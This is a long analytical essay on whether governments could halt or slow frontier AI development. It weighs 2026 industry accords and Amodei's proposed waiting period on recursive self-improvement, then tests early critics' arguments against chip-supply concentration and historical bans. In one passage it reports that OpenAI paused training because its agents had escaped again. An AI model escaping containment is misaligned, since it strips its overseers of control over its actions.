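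On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on each model, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Basu summed it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

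Amodei tried again on November 30, this time with an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and include some means of pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

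Anthropic also acted alone. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day waiting period. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would follow.

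### Unwilling or unable?

Of all these calls, only the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement asked for a halt. Both were petitions from people with no authority over the laboratories, and no government took up either request. The record therefore contains no case of a government ordering a halt to AI and failing to enforce it. Anyone who thinks a halt is possible can fairly object that people have hardly tried. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf makes a broader version of this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), where he writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He argues that regulation shapes what markets reward, and that the present race among a few unrestrained companies is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

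Defenders of the critics reply, with good reason, that the critics predicted this lack of effort. Yudkowsky thought humanity lacked the unity for a ban, and More expected the world never to agree to one. On this view, the unanswered petitions are the predicted result, and it makes little sense to demand that someone first make a serious attempt at a ban when the critics' claim is that nobody will.

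How far this supports the critics depends on why nobody tried. The critics blamed competition, not disbelief in the danger. Johnson's answer and Trump's wish to keep the American lead both fit that explanation well. But Trump also thinks the warnings are exaggerated, so his position does not show what he would do if he believed them. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident, which leaves open that an incident could change minds.

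Amodei's reason for rejecting the 2023 pause fits the critics' explanation even less. In his September essay he wrote that a pause "made little sense" then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He was objecting to the timing, and he no longer thinks that objection applies. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

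The reply is also too hard to disprove. If both inaction and a failed attempt would confirm the critics' view, only a successful halt could count against it. A fairer test looks for smaller events that their reasoning makes unlikely. If whoever stops falls behind, companies should be very reluctant to stop even briefly, and investors should punish those that do.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI paused training after the July incident, and in late September Fortune reported that it was pausing for a second time because its agents had escaped again. When Anthropic announced its delay, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh. This is only weak evidence against the idea that any pause is ruinous, because the pauses were short compared with what Joy or the 2023 signers had wanted, and one morning's share price is a poor guide to what a delay will cost. Karpf also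 points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a leader can spare a few weeks more easily than a company that is behind.

Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic set itself a wait of only 14. The gap may have other causes, such as the practical difficulty of a new rule, but it is what one would expect of a company willing to wait longer if its rivals must too. If so, Kurzweil was right about the pressure on anyone who stops alone. The gap also suggests that a common rule could achieve more than separate promises.

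In 2008 Yudkowsky called a halt impossible, but a slowdown only a difficult majoritarian strategy. Nearly all the proposals of 2026 ask for a slowdown. Their poor results so far fit his view that a slowdown would be difficult, but they aren't evidence that a halt is impossible. If Congress passed Amodei's speed limit next year, that wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about a halt either.

In September, a majority in favor of slowing down looked closer than the critics might have expected, because the heads of four rival companies endorsed a slowdown within a day. They lacked a government willing to require one. That may change, as Parekh (2026), in a second post titled *AI*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, although Trump could still veto a bill and a Democratic majority might not favor a slowdown.

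Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that slow politics is another reason for the lack of action. It compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. If he is right, some of the failures since 2023 may be delays. But AI moves so fast that acting too late may be little better than never acting.

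More's forecast that the world would not relinquish AI has held up, and the pressure Kurzweil described is evident. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that someone would eventually break any halt, remains untested because none of the calls from 2023 to 2026 led to a halt. The most powerful government in the world rejected even a slowdown, so nobody knows whether holdouts could have defeated a halt that it supported.

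## The case that the critics were right until the world changed

Someone can want governments to halt AI today and still think that the early critics of a halt had good reasons in 2001. On this view, nobody could have enforced a ban on something that a clever programmer might build at home. The most capable AI now depends on scarce chips and enormous data centers, which governments can find and control, so the critics' argument no longer applies.

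### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky looks like the best witness for this view, because he has held both positions. In 2001 he called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility", and he repeated this judgment in the draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2006). In *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, he said that civilization was not handling the problem of making AI friendly. He did not expect that to change, so the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) was to "just go do it" by gathering people who could work on the theory and finding money to pay them.

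By his own account this did not work. On April 1, 2022, in a post that passed for an April Fool's joke, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard" and that survival was "unattainable" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Less than a year later he called for a worldwide shutdown.

In TIME on March 29, 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He had refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter because he thought a six-month pause asked for too little. Under his plan, governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country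 outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares propose a treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

The reasons he gave in 2023 had little to do with chips. One was that he had run out of alternatives. Two days after the article appeared, he called the ban an "ultimate last resort" and wrote that he had spent twenty years "trying to have there be options that were Not This". Another was how people outside the industry reacted. Friends had told him that when these people first heard that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might cause human extinction, they answered "maybe we should not build AGI, then". This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he found it saner than the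 responses he had met in two decades of talking to people in the field.

He also stopped assuming that a halt needed everyone's consent. He still thought a plan would be hopeless if every country had to join voluntarily, but he thought a coalition of nuclear powers could act without Russia, for example, if its members were ready to destroy a Russian data center and risk retaliation. He called such a policy extraordinary and added that "there's extraordinary, and then there's impossible". Under his 2008 classification, adding force changed a halt from a unanimous strategy to a majoritarian one.

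Both the idea and the precedent predated the 2023 plan. Bostrom had proposed a similar coalition against nanotechnology in 2002, and the precedent Yudkowsky cited, Israel's airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, took place in 1981, twenty years before he dismissed relinquishment. The new element was a target that could be found. An airstrike cannot stop a lone hacker whom nobody has located, but a large GPU cluster has a known location, as the 2023 plan assumes.

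His change of mind is weaker evidence than it seems. He did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, and wrote "I expect that we all die." He moved from thinking a halt impossible to thinking it possible but very unlikely, which is still close to More's "practically zero". Anyone who believes everyone will die without a halt has reason to support a plan for one, even if its chance of success is tiny. So the view that the world changed has to rest on facts about how people build AI.

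### Fewer chipmakers, larger factories

The number of companies making the most advanced chips has fallen steeply since the early 2000s. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, cites a 2012 presentation that counted 20 manufacturers at the 130-nanometer generation, the most advanced around 2001, and five at the 22- and 20-nanometer generation. The blog Spinach Forest (2025) quotes Charles Rosenbauer's count of about 40 leading chipmakers in 2000 and "two or three" in 2025. The two are TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, and Intel is the doubtful third. The counts for the early 2000s differ by a factor of two, perhaps because people disagree about which companies were at the leading edge.

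Rising costs drove most of the others out. Rosenbauer thinks a leading factory now costs more than $100 billion, while Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) puts it at up to $20 billion, including the research to develop the manufacturing process. Even the lower figure is about ten times what a factory cost in 2003.

The machines that print circuits onto silicon come from even fewer companies. In 2001 ASML of the Netherlands competed with Nikon and Canon of Japan to make the most advanced ones. The best chips now require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. According to Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law*, TSMC's 5-nanometer process, introduced in 2020, was the first to need these machines.

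| | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies making the most advanced chips | 20 (130 nm) | 5 (22/20 nm, 2012) | *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| The same, by Rosenbauer's count | about 40 (2000) | 2 or 3 (2025) | Spinach Forest |
| Cost of a leading chip factory | $2 billion (2003) | up to $20 billion (2023) | *Slowing Moore's Law*; Stanford Emerging Technology Review |
| Price of a lithography machine | $40 million (2009) | about $150 million (2020) | *Slowing Moore's Law*; Stratechery |
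| Price of one TSMC wafer, newest process | $1,650 (2004) | $16,988 (2020) | Stratechery |

Yudkowsky expected Moore's law to bring AI within reach of states, then factions, then a hacker in a basement. That requires computing power to keep getting cheaper, which denser chips alone don't guarantee. By Stratechery's figures, the price of a billion transistors from TSMC fell from $6.87 in 2004 to $1.45 in 2019, then rose to $1.74 with the 5-nanometer process. If the price had halved every two years, it would have reached about four cents by 2019. The cost of computation has fallen faster than the price of transistors, because designers now get more work out of each one. Still, a hacker can afford less computation than a simple reading of Moore's law would suggest.

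### How much computing AI turned out to need

Training a leading model takes far more computation than any individual can afford. In the Keep the Future Human essay *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that developers report every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and that governments cap training at 10²⁷. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, at about twice the reporting threshold, and Altman said it cost more than $100 million.

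In March 2001, by Yudkowsky's estimate, a single chip performed about a billion (10⁹) operations per second. IBM had announced a supercomputer for 2005 that would perform a million times as many. The time each would need to reach Aguirre's reporting threshold is easy to work out:

- One chip of 2001: 10²⁵ ÷ 10⁹ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years
- IBM's planned supercomputer: 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 320 years

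Nobody in 2001 could have trained such a model, in a garage or anywhere else. But McGinnis was right in 2010 that people could do important AI research cheaply. Two years later, three researchers in Toronto needed two gaming graphics cards and less than a week to train AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks. During the following decade, leading work became too large to do in a garage.

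AI development now takes place in buildings that are hard to hide. The largest AI data centers under construction will draw a gigawatt of electricity or more, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data center that size needs power lines, cooling equipment and a large construction crew, all visible to neighbors and in satellite images. Chip factories are conspicuous too, but *Slowing Moore's Law* describes one that used only 55 to 65 megawatts. Anyone who wants to verify a halt would still face the harder problem of finding out what a data center's owners are running inside.

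### Applying Bostrom's exception

Bostrom thought a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult "at least" for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Frontier AI does not need rare materials in the ordinary sense, since silicon is abundant, but it does need large manufacturing plants, because only a few enormous factories can make the chips. Aguirre goes further and compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Bostrom had rejected this comparison with nuclear weapons for nanotechnology, and McGinnis had rejected it for AI.

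So on its own terms, Bostrom's argument about watertight bans no longer covers frontier AI as companies build it now. A ban could still be difficult. Bostrom used the words "at least" to mark the cases he was confident about, and he left the others open. He also gave two other reasons for doubt, the number of independent powers and the weakness of surveillance. The first still applies. He expected the second to change, and even recommended promoting surveillance technology, partly because it could make necessary regulation easier to enforce.

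He also wrote, making no exception for large plants, that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. If he was summarizing the difficulties of enforcement, this claim weakens as those difficulties do. But if he meant that people will always find a way to develop something so profitable, AI fits his description better now than it did in 2002.

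The exception also applies only to building new frontier models. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with a copy can pass it on, and Aguirre notes that software crosses borders "trivially". A government could stop the next training run more easily than recall a model people have already downloaded.

The exception isn't permanent either. Aguirre expects caps on computing power to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and better algorithms may make the caps irrelevant or force governments to lower them. Yudkowsky's plan to keep lowering the cap responds to the same problem. His old sequence of states, factions and hackers could still happen, but much later than he feared.

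### Why insight looked scarcer than computing power

In 2001 most people who thought about the question expected someone to create AI once computing power reached that of a human brain. Yudkowsky focused instead on how intelligent researchers had to be to build an AI. He thought this requirement would fall as computers improved, and that AI would arrive when the most capable project could meet it. He wrote that nobody knew how much computing power an AI would take, and that "it probably depends on how smart the researchers are".

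This was a reasonable guess when computing power was abundant and growing quickly. He thought there might be a billion computers on the internet, though nobody had a recent count. If a brilliant design could run on ordinary machines, only the design was missing. His 2006 draft added an argument from biology. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, with about six times the prefrontal cortex, yet people can do far more. He took this to suggest that software matters more than hardware, and doubted that a thousandfold increase in hardware would produce close to a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

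He did allow for a different outcome. He thought one factor would be whether differences in researchers' intelligence counted for more than differences in funding. He also wrote that with enough computing power, "directed evolution" could work as well as deliberate design or better. Modern training is not evolution, but it also produces abilities that nobody designs by hand. As Kraus describes it, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure and let a fairly simple algorithm adjust them as it processes trillions of words.

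Yudkowsky had associated such methods with computing power so plentiful that "any good hacker" might build an AI. The methods succeeded much earlier, when only a few rich companies could afford enough computing power. He came close to foreseeing the method but misjudged who could use it. That error matters a great deal for a ban, because inspectors can count chips but have no similar way to keep track of good ideas.

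### A changed world or better knowledge?

Between 2001 and 2023, the production of advanced chips became concentrated in a few companies, and people learned that the first route to powerful AI would use enormous amounts of computing power. The view that the world changed tends to conflate these two developments. The concentration of chip production was a change in the world, but the need for so much computing power may have been a fact all along that nobody had yet discovered.

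An informed critic in 2003 would have had good reason to doubt that costs would push nearly everyone out of chipmaking. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes an article from that year that tested Rock's law, also known as Moore's second law, a rule of thumb that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles every four years. By that rule, a factory should have cost $10 billion in 2003. It actually cost $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s, because factories had become more productive instead. Costs started to climb again soon afterward, to $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010.

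In 2001, chips already came from large, identifiable factories, but nobody knew whether an AI would need more chips than people already owned. If it could run on a few of the computers already in homes and offices, controls on the factories would come too late to stop it.

Gwern's essay shows how long this remained uncertain. It argues that chip factories are so few and so expensive that governments could slow computing by regulating them, much as advocates of a halt argue now. But the essay's aim was to delay brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. Estimates of the computing power this would take ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second. The essay suggests that AI built from good algorithms might need much less, so slower chips would make AI more likely to arrive before emulation. Someone could therefore understand the chipmaking bottleneck very well and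 still not see it as a way to stop AI.

A halt based on chips depends both on AI needing a lot of computing power and on few companies making the best chips. If AI ran well on any laptop, controlling the three companies that make the best chips would not help. If AI needed a gigawatt of power but 20 companies in many countries could supply the chips, governments would have many more factories to control.

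The claim that the critics were right until the world changed is therefore correct about chipmaking and doubtful about AI. If powerful AI always required this much computing power, the hacker in the basement was never a threat in those years, and a ban in 2001 would have been easier to enforce than the critics believed, though their belief could still have been reasonable. There may also be an undiscovered method that needs far less computing power. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence does not require large amounts of electricity. Experience since 2012 has shown only which method worked first, and much of the critics' argument would apply again if someone found a more efficient one.

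### What has made restraint harder

Critics of this view can point out that several changes since 2001 have made restraint harder. When Joy proposed relinquishment, people who gave up AI would have lost mainly their hopes for it. Now investors have put huge sums into OpenAI and Anthropic, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. A government that ordered a halt would face shareholders, workers and customers with something to lose. It could spare most users by banning only models better than the existing ones, but investors are paying in large part for those better models.

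The knowledge has spread as well. In 2001 nobody knew how to build a powerful AI. Today thousands of engineers do, and researchers have published many of the basic methods. Bostrom warned in 2002 that once many people share a technology, it becomes extremely hard to prevent its further spread. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, but that is no longer possible for much of what matters in AI. Advocates of a halt now propose controlling chips because the knowledge can't be withdrawn.

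The concentration of chipmaking makes a ban easier to enforce, and the United States has already used it to restrict what China can buy. Anyone who rejected Joy's proposal because of the hacker in the basement therefore has reason to reconsider. But the money and the users make governments less likely to agree to a ban, so there is more evidence now than in 2000 for Kurzweil's objection that nobody would willingly forgo the gains.

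## The case that the critics were mistaken from the start

A harsher view is that the arguments against halting AI were poor even in 2001, when nobody knew how much computing power AI would take. On this view, people who believed AI might kill everyone should have searched hard for ways to stop it, but they gave up almost at once.

The fullest version of this view is *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published in December 2022, three months before the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. She wrote mainly about her colleagues in AI safety, not about the people who answered Joy two decades earlier. But Yudkowsky belongs to both groups, and she discusses him by name. She also credits him and Bostrom with persuading her and others to worry about AI.

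### Grace's complaint

Grace opens with a caricature of a conversation. Some people say that AI might kill everyone, so they will design a superintelligence that is perfectly good to prevent it. After a decade and a half, they find this too hard. Someone then suggests trying to stop people from building dangerous AI, and they reply that coordinating so many people would be unrealistic.

Most of the measures she had in mind were undramatic, such as persuading funders to stop paying for risky work, agreeing in advance when laboratories should pause, or reducing the supply of computing power. She also included halting a category of work until developers could be confident it was safe, so her argument covers moratoriums as well as slowdowns. She had spent months collecting people's reasons for not trying, and answered most of them.

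| Reason for not trying | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| A delay only postpones death by a few years | Each year gives safety research, politics and public opinion time to change |
| Nobody could convince enough people | The median machine-learning researcher in a survey already saw a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity, and convincing ten laboratory leaders might be enough for a decent slowdown |
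| The whole world cannot coordinate | People often converge without a treaty, through shared interests, social disapproval or similar local laws |
| Careful countries and companies would lose the race | If the winner would probably die too, racing may not pay |
| Campaigning would turn AI researchers into enemies | Many of them also see the danger, and people outside AI safety could do the campaigning |
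| Ignorant regulators would write bad rules | Slowing an activity takes much less understanding than making it go well |
| Humanity would never get the benefits | Delays usually end, and narrower AI could still advance medicine |
| Fast progress now may be safer | Possibly, but the arguments could go either way |

Her answer about regulators is the strongest argument against the early critics. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that no law could both be verifiable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which consists of self-contained parts. A programmer who did not understand the idea would just write code that looked modular. This is a good objection to a law that tells developers how to make AI safe, but a weak one to a law that limits how much AI they build, because officials can enforce a limit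 without knowing what makes an AI friendly.

Grace left one important argument against delaying AI unanswered. Some people held that advanced AI would protect humanity from other catastrophes, so delaying it would leave everyone exposed for longer. Bostrom had put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up partly for this reason. Grace listed the argument, but her only response was a footnote saying she had not heard it lately.

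### The double standard

Grace believed most strongly that people judged technical safety research and slowing AI by different standards. In safety research, she wrote, "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts", while people treated a difficulty with slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject. If Yudkowsky had treated the obstacles to safety research that way in 2005, he would have given up on it.

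Yudkowsky had a reason for treating a halt differently from designing a safe AI. A small group could try to design one without anyone's permission, and might need to succeed only once. A halt would need the continuing cooperation of governments and companies that did not share the group's beliefs. That is a good reason for a small nonprofit to start with the design. But it doesn't justify ignoring a halt, which could have deserved a few researchers even if it was less promising, especially since he considered the design problem extremely hard too.

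Grace may have been too optimistic. She guessed that convincing ten laboratory leaders would bring "a decent slow-down," but admitted she had little evidence for this. When the heads of four leading companies endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, only a few short delays followed.

### Treating an imperfect ban as worthless

Grace suspected that many of the dismissals came from a bad habit of treating any force, however small, as unlimited. A ban that missed one project therefore seemed worthless, and a temporary delay seemed like no delay. She admitted that this diagnosis might be unfair.

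Yudkowsky argued that if one unsafe AI system can kill everyone, stopping most unsafe systems is not enough. He later compared the situation to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs is bound to turn up eventually.

But it matters how fast someone deals the cards. Suppose that 20 projects each have a 2% chance per year of building a fatal AI, independently of one another, and that a leaky ban would stop 18 of them. The chance of surviving ten years is then:

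- With no ban: 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%
- With two projects left: 0.98²⁰, or about 67%
- With two projects left, each five times as dangerous: 0.90²⁰, or about 12%

These numbers are invented, but they show what the critics needed to prove. More and McGinnis argued that partial restraint would do harm because it would leave AI to the worst people. In this example, it does harm only if each remaining project is more than about nine times as dangerous as the average project before the ban. None of the critics estimated how much more dangerous the remaining projects would be.

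Yudkowsky himself did not always reason in all-or-nothing terms. In the same 2001 work, he considered a future with so much computing power that a project could gain speed by neglecting safety. He wrote that humanity might survive that with ten competing first-rank projects, "but not a hundred". If so, a policy that cut the number of projects from a hundred to ten would be very valuable, even though it would not be relinquishment.

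He was still right that a leaky ban could not permanently solve the problem. If the yearly risk stays constant, disaster eventually comes, so the value of a delay depends on how people use it. Grace thought they would probably find some use for it, since each year gives humanity another eight billion person-years. She also pointed out how quickly people changed their minds in February 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Yudkowsky's fear that a delay would work against safety was reasonable for a ban that did not restrict chips.

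Bostrom did not make this mistake, since he accepted that some bans can work despite leaks.

### What earlier bans show

The critics also arguably ignored the many times people had held back a valuable technology. Grace lists nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and large amounts of medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

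Grace concluded that economic forces are weaker than people assume, and cited penicillin as another example. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed around 300,000 Americans in 1930. The delay shows that a valuable invention can go undeveloped for years, but it's poor evidence that people can hold one back once they see its value, as investors already do with AI.

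Yudkowsky now argues from precedent too. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, he and Soares point out that every American state requires hair stylists to pass a licensing exam, and they think the United States essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry through regulation. In 2001 he denied that governments could prevent an invention everywhere, and these examples show only that they can obstruct an industry at home.

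Three cases come closer to that: human reproductive cloning, biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals.

In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many governments then outlawed human cloning, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Yudkowsky, one of the critics, discussed human cloning in 2001, when some researchers were already claiming that they would do it. He thought opposition might keep cloning "a highly secretive, expensive proposition conducted in Third World nations". Restraint has worked better than he thought likely. It has held without a binding global treaty, which counts against the idea that a halt needs a world government.

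Cloning is an easy technology to halt, however. It has no obvious military use, the market for it is small, and most attempts to clone animals fail. A country that cloned its citizens would wait decades for any advantage. Secretly cloning a person would not endanger the rest of the world.

Biological weapons resemble AI more closely in their military importance, and Joy drew hope from the 1972 convention that banned them. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons program. The program came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organization that posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

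That history was public when Joy wrote, and it supports the critics. A superpower broke the ban on a huge scale for about two decades, and the convention had no inspectors to catch it. Most other countries did avoid making such weapons, but partly because they doubted the weapons were useful. The convention also put few limits on industry, since companies could still sell vaccines and drugs, whereas a halt to AI would forbid products that companies badly want to sell.

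Manufacturers valued ozone-destroying chemicals for use in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out almost all of them, and every member of the United Nations joined. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. When emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists detected them in the atmosphere and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions later fell.

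This treaty is the best evidence that governments can restrict a profitable product around the world and deal with cheats. But manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and armies had little reason to object. The treaty could also survive a few years of illegal production without disaster. Under an AI halt, the closest substitutes would be existing chatbots and closely supervised medical AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares would let people keep. Companies spending billions on better models would hardly consider that a fair exchange.

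None of these technologies had both great military and great commercial value, and a single violation would not have been fatal to everyone in any of these cases. The precedents refute the general claim that people always develop whatever they can. They leave mostly intact Bostrom's narrower claim about preventing the development of lucrative technologies, because governments banned ozone-destroying chemicals and biological weapons after they had been developed. Only the restraint on cloning came before anyone had used the technology on people, and cloning people was never going to be very lucrative.

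### "Impossible" and "practically zero"

The critics' wording was stronger than their evidence. Yudkowsky wrote that he did "not see any possible means" of relinquishing a technology like AI, but this shows only that he had not thought of one. He also wrote that nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need. If it needed a great deal, the lone hacker in his argument could not build one. Enforcement depended on this unknown, so he should not have been nearly certain that a halt was unenforceable.

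Suppose a reader in 2001 saw a one-in-five chance that AI would need machines only governments and large companies could afford, and a one-in-ten chance that, if it did, governments would agree on a halt and enforce it. The chance of a successful halt would then be at least 2%. That is too high to call a halt "impossible", but it is not far from More's "practically zero". More's forecast was about a global agreement to give up several technologies, and his pessimism about that was reasonable.

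Even so, a 2% chance should have mattered to anyone who thought extinction likely. A small chance of preventing everyone's death would justify at least some research into how a halt might work. Calling a halt "impossible" is harmful because it makes such research look pointless.

Each side has also offered a psychological explanation of the other's view. Yudkowsky attributed the appeal of relinquishment to an emotional need to do something, "even if it's the wrong thing". Grace thought that some of her colleagues wanted AI to arrive in time to save their own generation from death, and that others disliked sounding like Luddites, the nineteenth-century English workers who smashed machines. Both may well be right about some people, but these motives don't show that either view is false.

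### What people could have known at the time

The critics' best defense is that in 2001 nobody had offered them a concrete mechanism for halting AI research. Joy had called for inspections and an oath, but he had not explained how an inspector would recognize forbidden AI research. It is easier to blame the critics for not considering limits on computing power now that people have spent years working out how such limits might work.

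Yudkowsky made this defense himself in May 2003. On a mailing list, he challenged supporters of regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable" that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said the challenge had defeated everyone so far. Three days later Bill Hibbard (2003), a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered it in an email with the subject line "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis". (SIAI was Yudkowsky's institute.)

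Hibbard proposed a rule for any machine that could learn and could perform more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, a tentative threshold. Human happiness would have to be the machine's only initial goal, and a program trained to recognize happy faces, voices and body language would measure its success. The strict version of the rule would let only a government project develop these machines. A looser version would allow licensed projects with inspectors on their design teams.

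He proposed enforcing the rule through the chip factories. "Computing chips are widely available, but chip factories aren't," he wrote. Manufacturers could build into every powerful chip a circuit that would detect its use in a large cluster and shut the chip down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Governments could restrict the most powerful chips to inspected computing centers. Police could recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people and some of them will talk. Treaties would extend the system abroad, with an international body modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities.

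Hibbard's goal for the machines was a bad one, because an AI rewarded for happy faces might produce them in ways nobody wants. But his enforcement plan did not depend on that goal, and it contains many of the measures that advocates of a halt propose today. He conceded that enforcement was hard and that he had no practical experience of it. He also listed events that could make the plan fail, such as a program reaching human-level intelligence on a machine 10,000 times less powerful than his threshold.

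He also wrongly assumed that chips would stop improving at around 10¹² operations per second, so that reaching the threshold would take a large cluster. By 2023 one leading AI chip could perform about 10¹⁵. His rule would eventually have applied to single chips, and governments would have had to raise the threshold or accept much tighter control over ordinary computing than he intended.

Hibbard was right about who would build powerful AI. Earlier that month he had predicted that it would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" rather than on researchers' desktop machines. Yudkowsky (2003), replying on the same mailing list, agreed that "the largest computers are the most dangerous", but for a different reason. He feared that people who did not understand intelligence could build an AI by brute force if they had enough computing power.

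Yudkowsky did not treat this as an argument for restricting the largest computers, though it sounds like one. He replied that he could not write any set of rules that would make a project safe if its researchers did not deeply understand the problem. He was mainly worried about an AI that improved itself very rapidly, and he was willing to leave slower, less dangerous systems to ordinary politics.

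Yudkowsky's own theory in 2001 had given him another reason to consider limits on chips. If faster computers made an unfriendly AI more likely, slower progress in hardware ought to help. But he doubted that anyone could halt Moore's law, and he wanted friendly AI to arrive before other dangerous technologies, above all nanotechnology, which might come first if computers slowed. His concern about which would come first looks much weaker now that AI has arrived and self-replicating nanomachines, which Joy and Bostrom had also feared, have not.

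The defense works for 2001 but is weak by mid-2003. Hibbard's email looks more impressive now than it would have then, because mailing lists were full of schemes and readers now notice the one that resembles later proposals. The critics did not have to accept his plan, but after May 2003 Yudkowsky could no longer say that nobody had named a specific regulation.

Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, argued in his book *Enough*, published the same year, that societies can choose to give up a technology. He mainly opposed the genetic engineering of human beings, though he also worried about robots and nanotechnology. His examples were China's abandonment of its great ocean voyages under the Ming dynasty, Japan's suppression of firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, and the Amish. These show that people can refuse something useful for a long time. They also fit Kurzweil's argument about competition,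 because China and Japan could not impose their choices on other countries, and foreign navies later forced both to open their ports.

A few years later, people close to Yudkowsky were treating the subject as open. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) addressed the standard reply that regulation would fail because countries compete. Supporters of that reply sometimes cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman described ways intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons, so the failure of nuclear controls would not settle whether AI controls could work. He was working at Yudkowsky's institute when he returned to AI arms races in an essay with the researcher Stuart Armstrong (Shulman and Armstrong, 2011). The essay began from the possibility that AI able to do AI research would greatly speed up technological progress by designing its own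 successors.

Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, first published in 2012, made the most detailed case that governments could control computing. By its count, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. It compared the industry to a bow tie, with many suppliers on one side, many users on the other, and a few factories in the middle that a regulator could target.

Accidents had already shown how much the supply of computer hardware depended on a few factories. In December 2010 a 0.07-second power interruption at a Toshiba memory-chip factory cut world production of that type of chip by 7.5% for the quarter. Floods in Thailand the next year hit a quarter of the world's capacity to make hard drives, and one bulk buyer did not see its earlier prices again until September 2013. Supply is fragile, but these accidents don't show that governments could keep it restricted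 for decades while buyers offered higher and higher prices.

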